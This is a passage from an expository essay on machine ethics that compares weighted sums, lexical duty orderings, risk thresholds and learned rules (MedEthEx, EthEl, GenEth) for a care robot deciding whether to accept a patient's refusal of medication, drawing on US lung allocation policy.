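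The committee chose the weights partly by asking people. In an exercise that closed in October 2020, 196 patients, professionals and members of the public compared attributes in pairs, using the analytic hierarchy process. According to Miller and Alcorn, the participants favoured about 25% each for urgency and survival after a transplant, 20% for children, 12% for previous donors and 10% for efficiency. That leaves 8% for the three biological attributes, but the same paper reports that participants gave biology approximately 40%, so the figures can't all be shares of one total.

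Simulations also gave the committee a reason for some weights that didn't depend on anyone's sense of their importance. A weight above 10% for blood type risked giving patients with types A and AB lower transplant rates than patients with types O and B, whom the weight was meant to help. The committee chose a weight of around 5% because it did most to even out the rates. The simulations produced 435 deaths on the waiting list under the old rules and 260 under the weights the committee eventually chose. Giving urgency twice the weight of survival after a transplant reduced the deaths to 231, but slightly more recipients died within two years of surgery (23.71% instead of 23.44%). The committee weighted urgency and survival after a transplant equally, as the participants had, because equal weights gave the best combined survival in the simulations.

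The committee overruled the participants on previous donors and cut the weight from 12% to 5%. Its reasons were that such candidates are extremely rare, that a higher weight would take weight from other attributes, and that the urgency rating already reflects any harm the donation did to the patient's health. The second reason is weak, because if all the other weights shrink in proportion, candidates who have never donated keep the same order. In giving the third, the committee overlooked the possibility that participants wanted to reward donors out of what Ross called gratitude, which has nothing to do with how ill the donors are.

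Early analyses found higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list, according to *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review article. The trade publication RT reports that the most urgent 5% of patients were three times less likely to die waiting than under the system in use before 2017. That comparison also includes the effects of a 2017 change to the distance rules, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the weights.

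The score also had an unexpected defect. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha, who works at one of the network's member institutions, says transplant rates for patients with blood type O fell after March 2023, and a correction that September raised them again. The network made the correction by giving type O more points, while keeping the weight at 5%.

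The larger revision began on 20 November 2025, when the network's board raised the weight of placement efficiency from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure. Hospitals and organ procurement organisations were increasingly placing lungs outside the order set by the score, and the board hoped that shorter distances would make the order easier to follow. Each of the other weights fell by about 6%.

But the board also replaced the scale for distance. Under the formulas in OPTN's policy text, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor's hospital used to get 2.8 fewer points than an identical patient at the hospital, and now gets 11.25 fewer. To make up for the distance, she used to need a lead in urgency of about 11% of the full scale, and now needs about 48%. The penalty for this distance became four times as large while the weight of efficiency rose by half, so comparing only the weights would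 miss most of the change.

Clinicians and patients objected strongly. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* reports that the professionals and transplant recipients on the network's lung committee unanimously opposed the change because they feared that more urgent patients would die waiting. In comments that OPTN published, Sinha argues that the board took points from biologically disadvantaged patients to solve an operational problem that better logistics could solve. Two transplant directors in Florida warn that older patients with scarred lungs, who already lose points for their expected survival after surgery, would lose more. The Foundation also quotes the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, which concluded that the board had not shown with rigorous evidence that there was a problem or that the remedy would work.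 The change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts a permanent version.

### From what people judge to what is right

Suppose a hospital ran an exercise like the one for lungs and the participants gave autonomy a weight of 1.5. This would be a fact about the participants. To treat it as evidence of how much autonomy matters, the designer has to assume that their answers respond only to moral considerations.

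People's judgements sometimes depend on how the question is asked. Freedman and colleagues mentioned age as an example when they asked which features a policy should consider, and they acknowledge that this probably led more people to name it. They also suspect that more people would have accepted criminal record as a criterion if asked about it directly. Only nine people named it, so it was left out of the second survey and received no weight. The order in which profiles appear on a screen can also affect people's answers, and the researchers reversed it for half the participants. This keeps the order from skewing the averages, but the choice of which attributes to ask about can't be balanced out in the same way.

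In the lung project, inferring weights from existing policy gave a very different result from asking people. Before the reform, researchers analysed the existing rules as if they were a weighted sum and found that proximity accounted for 81% of the total weight. When members of the community that had lived under those rules for years took part in the comparison exercise, they gave efficiency about 10%. Probably nobody had ever intended the 81%, which resulted from sorting candidates by distance before considering anything else. If so, existing policies are poor evidence of what people value, and asking them was an improvement.

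Averages can also hide disagreement. Suppose ten people each give non-maleficence and beneficence a weight of 1. Six of them give autonomy 1 and four give it 2.5. The average is 1.6, so the robot accepts the patient's refusal, although six of the ten weightings lead to calling the nurse. The median is 1, which gives the majority's verdict but would stay at 1 even if the other four raised their weight to 100. Someone has to choose between the mean and the median, and can't make that choice from the ten answers alone.

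Freedman and colleagues relate their method to theories that treat voting as a way to estimate an underlying truth. On that view, 81% of people choose the healthier patient because she has the better claim, and the other 19% are mistaken. But the split could equally come from two groups with settled, opposing views about whether past cancer should count at all. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same score in both cases. Even if there is a truth to estimate, averaging removes only errors that point in different directions, so a prejudice that most participants share will remain in the weights however many people take part.

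The weights therefore depend on who takes part. In the lung exercise, most groups ranked efficiency low, but people associated with organ procurement organisations, which arrange the transport, did not. With more of them among the 196 participants, efficiency would have had a higher weight from the start. Valapour describes the weights as reflecting a "collective ethos of the lung transplant community", but that community includes surgeons, patients and transport coordinators who want different things. In the kidney study, the participants were aged 19 to 70, with an average age of 37, and they judged being 70 to be the worst of the three drawbacks. They may have been right, but a panel of 70-year-olds might have judged differently, and the researchers warn that their participants may not represent the general population.

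One remedy is to ask experts, which helps most with facts. A participant who doesn't know how often skin cancer returns after remission can't judge how much that cancer should count against a patient, and Freedman and colleagues say that anyone who sets real priorities should have expert advice on such matters. But they doubt that medical training helps much in judging how important it is that a patient has small children. A designer could have doctors set the scores and the public set the weights, but doctors might still influence the weights. People need to know what a missed dose does before they can say how much autonomy should count against it, and a doctor who tells them will find it hard not to convey her own view.

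Even so, if informed people from several groups gave similar answers to differently worded questions, and kept to them after hearing each other's reasons, as reflective equilibrium requires, a designer would have a decent reason to use weights in the range they agreed on. Neither project met that standard. The kidney study was a proof of concept, published with advice against using its weights. The lung committee drew on 196 volunteers and its own judgement, and relied on simulations where it could.

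### Authority without correctness

A defender of the lung score can reply that nobody needs to show that 25% is the correct weight for urgency. Lungs are scarce, someone has to set priorities, and patients are entitled to have them set by a fair public procedure. Such a procedure can resolve the complaint about authority without resolving the separate complaint about correctness.

The original lung score gives this reply reasonable support. Federal rules make the network's board responsible for allocation policy and list aims the policy must serve, including the best use of organs, access for patients and efficient placement. The committee published its proposal, took comments for two months in 2021, and let anyone try different weights on sample cases with an online tool. A patient who didn't get a lung could find out how the points worked and who had set them. The designer who gave autonomy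 a weight of 1.5 in his office can't point the patient's daughter to any comparable public process.

The procedure didn't guarantee good results, and within months the points had worked out badly for patients with blood type O. But the procedure included monitoring, and the network revised the points that September. A public procedure is more useful if it lets people correct the weights, not just approve them.

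The dispute over the 2025 revision shows how a body with legal power can still lose some of its authority. A weight of 15% for efficiency was plausible. The committee had simulated it in 2021, and the simulation projected 269 deaths on the waiting list instead of 260, although it used the old distance scale. Many of the critics were angry that the board overrode its own specialists and left public comment until after the vote, and they could have made that complaint even if 15% had been exactly right.

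A care home could follow the better example. It could publish the robot's scores and weights, let residents, relatives and staff argue about them, and review the results every year. If they settled on 1.2 for autonomy, the daughter could find out who had decided and ask them to reconsider. She might still think that 1.2 gives her mother's refusals too little weight, and the agreement of most people in the home would not show that she was wrong.

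## Lexical ordering of duties

If the people in the care home can't agree on a weight for autonomy, they could rank the duties instead. A lexical ordering is a strict ranking in which a lower duty matters only when the actions tie on every higher one. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the second letter only when the first letters match. "Azure" comes before "baby" even though z is at the end of the alphabet.

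Rawls coined the term "lexical priority" for one possible answer to his priority problem, as Martin Smith notes in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. Rawls's first principle of justice gives everyone an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that all can share, and his second limits social and economic inequalities. The first has lexical priority over the second, so basic liberties "can be restricted only for the sake of liberty", as quoted in Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice*. Under this rule, a government may not silence its critics to make its poorest citizens richer, however large the gain. *Lexical priority* (2015), an encyclopedia entry, says that Rawls wanted a systematic, non-utilitarian alternative to intuitive balancing.

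In the reminder case, Notify scores +1 on non-maleficence and Accept scores −1. If non-maleficence comes first, the robot tells the nurse, and the other two duties make no difference. If autonomy comes first, Accept wins, +2 to −1. If beneficence comes first, Notify wins again. Four of the six possible orderings therefore give Notify.

### How a ranking relates to a sum

With whole-number scores from −2 to +2, a weighted sum can reproduce any strict ranking of three duties exactly. Give the top duty a weight of 25, the middle duty 5 and the bottom duty 1. Two actions can differ by at most 4 points on any duty. An action that leads by one point on the top duty therefore gains 25, and the most it can lose on the other two is

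$$4 \times 5 + 4 \times 1 = 24.$$

It still wins by 1. If the actions tie on the top duty, a one-point lead on the middle duty is worth 5, more than the 4 points an action can lose on the bottom one.

The weights are powers of 5 because the scale has five levels. Adding 2 to every score turns an action's scores into digits from 0 to 4, and the weighted total is then the number they form in base five. Notify becomes 331 and Accept becomes 114 when the duties are in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy. We find the larger number by comparing the first digits, and we compare the next digits only if the first are equal. Ross's seven duties would need a top weight of $5^6$, or 15,625.

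On this scale, a strict ranking is a weighted sum with extreme weights, so it can't produce any set of verdicts that a weighted sum can't. For example, the nurse whose three verdicts fitted no set of positive weights could not keep all three by ranking her duties.

The weights must grow as the scale gets finer. Half-point steps give nine levels and require weights of 81, 9 and 1. Steps of a hundredth give 401 levels and require a top weight of 160,801. If scores can take any value between −2 and +2, no finite weights preserve the lexical ordering. Suppose the top duty has weight $W$ and the next has weight $w$. An action that leads its rival by $\varepsilon$ on the top duty but trails by 4 on the next gains $\varepsilon W$ and loses $4w$ relative to that rival. However large $W$ is, the action scores lower overall when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $4w/W$.

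Debreu proved in 1954 that no function, whether or not it is a weighted sum, can represent a lexical order on two continuous scales by giving each option a single real number. Suppose there were such a function, with non-maleficence ranked above autonomy. At each level of non-maleficence, the option with the most autonomy would get a higher number than the option with the least, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels couldn't overlap, because every option with more non-maleficence ranks above every option with less. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so each level would need its own fraction. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so the function can't exist.

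One might try an infinite weight instead. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) considers this for a hospital robot whose moral principles fall into ranked classes. When the robot knows all the facts, the highest-ranked principle that applies decides what it may do. Otherwise, the robot multiplies the probability of each possible situation by a number for the importance of each principle that applies there, and adds up the results for each action. Ordinary finite numbers meet the Archimedean condition, so enough lower-ranked principles can outweigh a higher one. The paper notes that enforcing a principle however unlikely it is to apply might require an infinite number.

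Infinite weights lose information that a ranking preserves. Smith describes a doctor choosing between three medicines that all cure a fatal disease. The first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance, and the third a minute chance. If a death is infinitely bad, all three medicines are equally bad in expectation, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. The doctor could then give any of them. Smith avoids this by assigning each outcome a list of numbers and comparing the lists in dictionary order. A death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1). The expected first entries for the three medicines are −0.2, −0.01 and almost 0, so the doctor must give the third.

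### The case for strict priority

With a ranking, the designer does not have to set trade-off rates, such as how much respect for a patient's wishes makes up for a day of stomach pain. The scores also only have to be in the right order, and the steps between them need not be equal. Relabelling +2 as +4 reversed the verdict of the equal-weights sum in the reminder case, but it changes no verdict under a ranking, because 2 and 4 are both greater than −1.

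The moral argument for strict priority is that some wrongs are too grave for any number of small benefits to justify. Rawls holds that each person has an inviolability that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override. The usual test case is a choice between killing an innocent person and giving many people a mild headache. According to Smith, Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks it obviously true that a life takes priority over any number of headaches, while Alastair Norcross has argued against it. If each headache adds the same finite amount, a weighted sum is consistent only with Norcross's view. Even if a designer made a life count for a million headaches, a million and one headaches would outweigh it.

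Strict priority also removes an awkward feature of Hooker and Kim's example of the innocent manager, where the score for violating her autonomy had to grow with the number of shareholders. If her autonomy ranks above the shareholders' benefit, it doesn't matter how many of them there are.

Baum and colleagues add an argument from trust, concluding that the public wants hard guarantees about some kinds of action. In their example, a robot is in a room with a patient who needs resuscitation. It has enough power to help, but not to get back to its charging station afterwards. If other emergencies are likely later, the robot may do more expected good by leaving to recharge. At least some ethicists would say that it ought to stay. Baum and colleagues think even those who disagree should worry that people who saw the robot leave would not trust it.

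This supports a constraint on the robot, but not really a ranking of duties. Ranking "save lives" first wouldn't keep the robot in the room, because recharging may save more lives. The designer would need a more specific principle that prioritizes the patient who needs help now.

### Small differences and idle duties

An obvious problem with strict priority is that a trivial difference on the highest-ranked duty can decide the choice, however large the differences on the other duties. Suppose a missed tablet would leave the patient with a slightly dry mouth, so Notify scores 0.01 higher than Accept on non-maleficence, while Accept scores 3 higher on autonomy. If non-maleficence comes first, the robot reports her to the nurse. The American rules for allocating donated lungs had a similar problem at the boundaries between classes, where a few miles could count for more than a patient's urgency.

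Baum and colleagues run into the same problem when they consider having the robot rule out every action with less than the greatest moral support before it considers its practical goals. An action with negligibly less moral support than another might serve the robot's purpose far better. They find it odd that so small a difference should be decisive, and propose adding the moral and practical considerations together instead. They acknowledge that nobody could then verify that the robot will always attempt a rescue when there is the slightest hope, since a less important principle that is much more likely to apply might outweigh the rescue. For autonomous weapons and trading systems, they would want stricter guarantees.

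Lower duties may also hardly ever matter. Suppose the scores of two actions were random, with each of the five values equally likely. The top duty would decide 80% of cases, the second 16% and the third 3.2%. With 401 levels, the top duty would decide 99.75%. Real scores aren't random, and ties are common when a duty doesn't bear on a choice. A duty to keep promises could rank first and still leave most choices to the duties below it, because most choices involve no promise. If beneficence ranked first, the lower duties would rarely matter, because some action would nearly always do slightly more good. Rawls supposed that a society could satisfy the principle of equal liberty and then turn to the next one, but that a principle of utility in first place would make all the others redundant.

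### Priority under risk

In practice, most choices carry some risk of violating the top duty. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody knows for sure whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose killing him is permissible if he is acting on purpose but absolutely forbidden if he is not. An absolutist then has to say how likely it must be that he is acting on purpose before anyone may shoot.

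Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sorts the possible answers into three kinds. These apply equally well to a care robot that must above all avoid serious harm.

If the designer forbids any risk of serious harm, the robot will be forbidden both to accept a patient's refusal of a vitamin tablet and to upset the patient by calling the nurse, because each has a tiny chance of causing such harm. If the designer instead has the robot choose whichever action carries less risk of serious harm, it can act, but the patient's wishes will count only when the two risks are exactly equal.

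Alternatively, the priority could apply only when serious harm is certain. Since harm is almost never certain, the priority would then make no practical difference.

The remaining option is a threshold, such as a 1% chance of serious harm. Below it, the robot weighs the risk against the patient's wishes, and above it, avoiding harm takes absolute priority. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains why this is hard to model. If some benefit can justify a small risk, it seems that a larger benefit should justify a larger risk, but a threshold implies that no benefit can justify a risk above a certain level.

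Thresholds also have trouble with repetition. Suppose 1,000 patients each refuse a tablet, and each refusal has an independent 0.5% chance of leading to serious harm. The robot may accept every one of them, since 0.5% is below the threshold. But the chance that at least one patient comes to serious harm is

$$1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 99.3\%.$$

If the threshold also applies to the whole series, the robot may accept each refusal, whatever it does about the others, but it may not accept them all. Huemer makes the same point about criminal courts. Over millions of trials, courts that use any standard of proof short of certainty will almost certainly punish someone innocent, so an absolute ban on creating that risk would rule out criminal justice.

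*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) is among the replies from defenders. One possible reply is to apply the threshold to each person separately. No patient in the example faces more than a 0.5% chance of harm, so the robot may accept all 1,000 refusals. This seems sensible for a hospital, but it doesn't help a patient who refuses the same tablet every day. If each refusal carries an independent 0.5% risk, her chance of serious harm over a year is about 84%, even though each day's risk is below the threshold.

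Huemer gives a more extreme counterexample. Suppose the threshold is a 10% risk to any one person. A soldier could end a war by shooting someone who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he could have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a missile, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in those cities faces more than a 10% risk, so the rule forbids the shooting and allows the missile strike.

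Huemer concludes that we should give up strict priority and let enough of any good outweigh any reason. If a harm that is sure to occur has weight $W$, the same harm with probability $p$ then has weight $pW$, so the weight changes continuously with the risk. A large $W$ still protects people from being harmed for the sake of all but extreme benefits. But we again have to justify the value of $W$.

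### What sets a threshold

A designer who wants to keep the ranking can use thresholds for the size of a harm as well as its probability. The simplest rule ignores any lead on the top duty that is smaller than some amount. Unfortunately, this can leave the robot going in circles. Suppose it ignores leads of less than 1 on non-maleficence and has three options:

| Action | Non-maleficence | Autonomy |
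|---|---|---|
| Tell the nurse now | 1.2 | −1 |
| Tell her at the end of the shift | 0.6 | 0 |
| Accept the refusal | 0 | +1 |

Telling the nurse later beats telling her now, because the difference of 0.6 in non-maleficence is too small to count and the options are ranked by autonomy instead. Accepting the refusal beats telling her later for the same reason. But telling her now beats accepting the refusal, because those two options differ by 1.2 in non-maleficence, which is large enough to count, so every option loses to another.

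A fixed line avoids the circle. The designer could treat non-maleficence as satisfied whenever an action scores at least −0.5, and use the lower duties to choose between the actions that pass. But the sharp jump remains, since an action that scores −0.49 passes and one that scores −0.51 fails. The position of the line can also determine the outcome of the reminder case, much as the weight of autonomy did. If autonomy is the second duty and the line is at −0.5, Accept fails and the robot calls the nurse. With the line at −1, both actions pass and the robot chooses Accept.

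Probability thresholds look just as arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why an act with a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be entirely acceptable when one with a 28% chance is strictly forbidden. He tries to derive a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. It is hard to see why anyone should choose a dominated option.

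In his example, you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise has infinite positive value and breaking one has infinite negative value. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Let $p$ be the probability that you promised.

| Value of at least | Chance if you paint | Chance if you go to the game |
|---|---|---|
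| 5 | 1 | $1-p$ |
| 20 | $p$ | $1-p$ |
| Infinite | $p$ | 0 |

Painting dominates if $p$ is at least $1-p$. This inequality sets the threshold for $p$ at 0.5, so nobody has to pick it by hand.

The result assumes that keeping a promise is as good as breaking one is bad. If keeping it is merely not wrong, painting is worth 5 whether or not you promised. Painting then cannot reach 20, while the game reaches it with probability $1-p$, so painting dominates only if you are certain that you promised. This matters for the care robot because we usually think of not harming a patient as avoiding a wrong, not as doing something extraordinarily good. Even where the argument works, a 50% threshold is far too high for a robot that might kill someone.

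Another approach, which Lee-Stronach (2018) defends in *Moral priorities under risk* and Smith develops, keeps strict priority but ignores only tiny risks. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to buy a friend some painkillers, although the drive might kill someone. If the chance of a death is one in 10 million and Smith's rule ignores risks below one in 5 million, the rule permits the drive but still forbids killing someone to cure headaches.

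The rule can fail if someone describes the outcomes too finely. Smith imagines 10 million pills that look alike, one of which is poisonous while the rest cure headaches. Giving a friend a random pill has a one in 10 million chance of killing them, so under the rule we ignore the danger. But if we list each pill as a separate outcome, every outcome has that same tiny probability, so we discard them all and have nothing left to evaluate. Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how improbable it is.

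Lee-Stronach and Smith both accept that the threshold can vary with the moral stakes. This is reasonable, since we would accept a slightly larger risk on the road to fetch insulin than to fetch painkillers. But a designer who raises the threshold as the benefit grows has to specify how much extra benefit justifies how much extra risk, and the ranking was meant to make such a trade-off rate unnecessary.

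### Whether an order needs a criterion

The patient's daughter can ask why non-maleficence comes first, just as she can ask why autonomy has a weight of 1.5, because a different order would have led to a different verdict.

A strict order needs even stronger justification than a set of weights. A designer might have good grounds for thinking that avoiding harm matters more than respecting autonomy, but those grounds only support giving non-maleficence a larger weight. Strict priority requires the further claim that no gain in autonomy could ever make up for any loss in non-maleficence. Ross, who would break a trivial promise to prevent a serious accident, does not support that claim, and Huemer counts Ross's theory among those with no strict priorities.

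One advantage of a lexical order is that there are few candidates. When the designer used his two confident judgements, about the refused vitamin and the severely harmful missed dose, to look for a weight, the reminder case stayed open, but only one of the six orders fits both. Autonomy can't come first, because the robot would then accept the dangerous refusal, and beneficence can't come above autonomy, because the robot would then report the vitamin. The remaining order puts non-maleficence first, autonomy second and beneficence third, and under it the robot calls the nurse in the reminder case.

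This would be a good argument if the designer already knew that some strict order was correct, but one more judgement could rule out every strict order. Suppose he is also confident that the robot should accept a fully autonomous refusal when the only harm is minor discomfort, which gives Notify a one-point lead on non-maleficence. The one remaining order gives the wrong answer here, so no order fits all three judgements. With the other weights at 1, an autonomy weight of either 1 or 2 fits all three, but the two weights give different answers in the reminder case.

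## Rule-based procedures

No strict order fits the designer's three judgements, but a simple rule does: the robot accepts a fully autonomous refusal unless the missed dose would do severe harm. It would therefore accept the refusal of the vitamin and the refusal that risks only minor discomfort, and it would call the nurse about the refusal that would do severe harm. It would also accept the refusal in the reminder case, where the harm is not severe. This procedure is rule-based because it decides by stated conditions and exceptions, without computing a total.

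The designer can follow this rule without a trade-off rate, but he could have chosen a different exception. "Unless the missed dose would cause more than minor discomfort" fits the same three judgements, but would make the robot call the nurse in the reminder case. The outcome now depends on the wording of the exception, as it depended before on the weight of autonomy.

### Specifications, exclusions and defaults

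The philosopher Henry Richardson argued in 1990 that people can often resolve a conflict by making a norm more specific instead of weighing it. They add details about who, when, how or why, so that anyone who follows the specified norm still counts as following the original one. "Prevent harm to patients" might become "prevent harm that patients have not knowingly accepted". The missed dose then no longer counts against Accept, and the conflict disappears. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, mention a broadly similar workflow by Townsend and colleagues, which derives concrete rules for machines from general principles.

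But a designer could equally turn "respect refusals" into "respect refusals, but keep the nurse informed of them", and then the robot would notify the nurse. Richardson considers a specification good if it makes a person's norms support one another better. This test applies reflective equilibrium to rules, so two careful people may again reach different conclusions.

Joseph Raz, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), described exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In his example, a friend offers Ann an investment late in the evening, and she has to decide that night. She turns it down without judging its merits, because she is too tired to trust her judgement. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her assessment of the investment, rather than a reason against the investment itself, so a more tempting offer need not change her decision.

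A designer might hold that a patient's fully autonomous refusal excludes any reason that concerns only her own good. The robot would then accept the refusal no matter how much harm the dose would prevent to her, but it would still call the nurse if her infection could spread to other patients. A single weight on autonomy can't produce this pattern, because enough harm to the patient herself would outweigh it. The designer would have to justify the scope of the exclusion, for example by explaining why it covers the patient's health but not her family's distress.

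Horty, in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), models reasons as default rules, which hold unless something defeats them. "Birds fly" supports the conclusion that Tweety flies until we learn that Tweety is a penguin, because the rule that penguins don't fly has priority. The reminder case might have these two defaults:

- If missing the dose would do harm, notify.
- If the refusal is fully autonomous, accept.

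Both conditions hold and the conclusions conflict, so the robot follows whichever default has priority. The scheme is more flexible than a lexical ordering because another rule can change the priority, for instance when a missed dose could kill. A rule can also cancel a default altogether, for instance when the patient's son has bullied her into refusing. In the basic theory, two weaker defaults don't combine to defeat a stronger one, so it makes no difference that the dose would also benefit the patient.

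The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Horty's approach may be compatible with a standard view of weighing, on which an action is permissible when no alternative is supported by weightier reasons. If so, a priority between two defaults may just express a comparison of weights, and a designer would have to defend the priority in the same way as that comparison.

### The rule that MedEthEx learned

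Michael Anderson and his colleagues used a program to find the rule. After Jeremy and W.D., they built MedEthEx, which advises health-care workers whether to try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses a recommended treatment or to accept the decision as final. The duties are the same three as in the reminder case. There are 18 possible cases (3 × 3 × 2), because the treatment may prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm, it may bring no benefit, some or a lot, and the refusal may or may not be fully autonomous.

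Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of the 18. Scores are in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try Again | Accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, on long-standing religious grounds | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept |
| A medicine that would ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept |
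| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, from a false belief that the cancer has gone | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try Again |
| Safe surgery to remove a disfiguring growth, out of depression | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try Again |

No weighted sum of these scores fits all four verdicts. The antibiotic and the chemotherapy respectively require

$$3w_{\text{aut}} > 4\,(w_{\text{nonmal}} + w_{\text{ben}}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_{\text{aut}} < w_{\text{nonmal}} + w_{\text{ben}},$$

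and no positive weights satisfy both. Strict rankings fail too, since autonomy would have to come first in the antibiotic case and could not come first in the chemotherapy case. This bears out the researchers' remark that linear weights are not expressive enough.

The scores are partly at fault, though. If acting on a fully autonomous refusal scores +8 instead of +2, a weighted sum with weights of 2 for non-maleficence, 1 for beneficence and 1.5 for autonomy reproduces the program's answers in all 18 cases. A designer who preferred the sum would have to explain why a fully autonomous refusal scores eight times as much as one that is less than fully autonomous.

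MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A positive example is a pair of actions in which the first is preferable to the second. Swapping the two actions gives a negative example, so the four verdicts supply eight examples. The program subtracts the second action's scores from the first's, which gives (−4, −4, 3) for accepting the refusal of the antibiotic. It starts with the rule that every action is preferable to every other, then adds and tightens conditions until the rule excludes the negative examples.

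The result has four clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference for each of the three duties. One action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause.

| Clause | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| 4 | −4 | 3 | −2 |

No difference can be lower than −4, so a minimum of −4 has no effect. Clause 1 therefore requires only a lead of 3 on autonomy, which in these cases means accepting a fully autonomous refusal. In Anderson and colleagues' verbal statement of the whole rule, a health-care worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or sacrifice a large benefit.

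To apply the rule to the reminder case, take Notify as the counterpart of Try Again, as the Andersons did in their next program. Accept minus Notify is

$$(-1-1,\; -1-1,\; 2-(-1)) = (-2, -2, 3),$$

which meets clause 1. Notify minus Accept is (2, 2, −3), which meets no clause, because every clause requires at least −2 on autonomy. The robot accepts the refusal.

The antibiotic verdict alone is enough to support this answer. If a fully autonomous refusal prevails when the patient will probably die, it should also prevail when less is at stake. Similar reasoning settles 12 of the 14 cases that the program was not trained on. The program outputs Try Again for the other two, where the refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to some harm or severe harm, with no separate benefit at stake.

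Anderson and colleagues say that the learned principle supports Ross's view that harming matters more than failing to benefit, since any harm justifies a challenge, while a loss of benefit must be large to justify one. That asymmetry depends on the case of some harm with no loss of benefit, but no training case involves harm alone. The Andersons report that ethicists agree with the program's answers to the unseen cases. If so, the support for Ross comes from the ethicists' agreement, and the program's contribution was to point out the case.

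### EthEl, GenEth and the value-driven agent

The Andersons then gave the learned rule to EthEl, their medicine-reminder robot. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest possible harm and benefit, and how many hours the harm takes to develop and the benefit to disappear. The scores change as the hours pass, and EthEl notifies an overseer once that is the better action under the rule.

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock simply add up the scores of the robot EthEl. Yet they also quote the Andersons' own description of the system, which refers to lower bounds on the differences between scores. The 2006 article on MedEthEx describes that method too, and its only sum of duties is the one in Jeremy. Baldi and colleagues make a similar mistake when they say that MedEthEx and EthEl compute a weighted sum before learning a rule.

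The two methods can lead to different actions. In Lucas and Comstock's example, reminding the patient eventually scores (2, 2, −1). Suppose not reminding her then scores (−2, −2, 2), keeping the autonomy score of 2 they gave it at the start. The totals are 3 and −2, so a robot that adds the scores would remind her. But the antibiotic case has the same scores, and there the learned rule favours leaving the patient alone. A robot that follows the rule can never override a refusal it scores as fully autonomous, however dangerous the refusal becomes.

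GenEth extends the method to other subjects through a dialogue with ethicists. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, explain that GenEth starts with every minimum at its lowest possible value and raises selected ones until the rule fits all the verdicts. The ethicists don't have to fix the list of duties beforehand. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicists can add a duty or a finer scale to distinguish them.

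The value-driven agent, a later robot for elder care, uses a rule of this kind with seven duties and ten clauses. Its duties include preventing harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, keeping commitments and staying ready for use. It tracks ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low and whether the patient has refused her medicine. A decision tree converts these facts into scores, and the clauses rank six possible actions. When a patient has been reminded to take her medicine and has refused, the robot ranks warning her that it will notify an overseer above notifying the overseer immediately. The two actions' scores differ only on autonomy, where warning scores −1 and notifying scores −2.

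The ten clauses and MedEthEx give different results in the reminder case. One clause favours an action that scores at least 1 higher than the alternative on preventing harm, and sets no limit on how much lower it may score on autonomy. With the scores of the reminder case, and 0 for the four other duties, Notify meets this clause and Accept meets none. None of the robot's ten facts records whether a refusal is autonomous, so the robot can't distinguish autonomous refusals from others, as MedEthEx's earlier rule requires. Ethicists' judgements shaped both rules, so a designer who wanted to rely on such judgements would still have to choose between the two rules.

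### Rules from first principles

Hooker and Kim want to avoid relying on ethicists' verdicts. They start from the idea that people act for reasons, so every action belongs to a plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". To be consistent, anyone who takes certain reasons to justify an action must accept that those reasons justify it for everyone. From this they derive three tests that a plan must pass.

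The first is generalisability. A person must be able to believe that her reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons did the same. A shopper who steals a watch because she wants one and can get away with it fails this test, because the shop would lock up its watches if everyone did so. In symbols, if agent $a$ does $A$ for reasons $C$, the plan passes only if

$$\Diamond_a P\big(\forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\big),$$

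where $P$ means "it is physically possible that" and $\Diamond_a$ means "$a$ can rationally believe that". The reasons must be as general as the person's real thinking. Otherwise an ambulance driver could misuse his siren and pass the test by describing a situation so unusual that hardly anyone else would ever be in it.

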